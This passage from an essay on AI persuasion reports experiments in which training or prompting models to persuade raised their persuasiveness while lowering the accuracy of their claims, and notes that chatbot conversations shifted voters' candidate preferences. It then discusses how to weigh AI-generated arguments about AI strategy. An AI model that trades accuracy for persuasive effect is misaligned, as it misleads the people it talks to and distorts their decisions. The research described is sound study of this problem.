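Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the listener had a smaller effect. The most effective instruction told the model to use as many facts and as much evidence as possible. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use more information, its share of accurate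 claims fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. This doesn't prove that the false claims made the model more persuasive, since a model producing more facts may just run out of true ones.

In the same month, Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that conversations with chatbots had also shifted voters' preferences between candidates in experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. Neither team studied arguments about AI strategy, which may be harder to fact-check because many of their steps are predictions.

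When anyone can generate a fluent argument against a good project as easily as against a harmful one, the existence of such an argument is almost no evidence that the project is harmful. Length and polish no longer show even that somebody thought the argument was worth the trouble of writing. Asking a chatbot for the ten strongest objections to a plan also invites the optimizer's curse, because the objections that seem strongest tend to be ones whose strength is overestimated.

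An argument's content can still be informative. A reader can ask for the best case on each side, check the disputed facts, and see whether the conclusion holds without the false claims. AI can help too, since the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Such a model could estimate the probability of each step in an argument, though its estimates for the long-run steps couldn't be checked soon.

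None of these experiments shows how often reversal arguments about AI strategy are correct. Tversky and Kahneman could use logic to identify wrong answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues could look up the facts. No one has a comparable way to check whether a pause or a safety technique does more harm than good. Researchers could start by collecting reversal arguments as people publish them, recording what each step predicts for the next year or two, and counting how many predictions come true.
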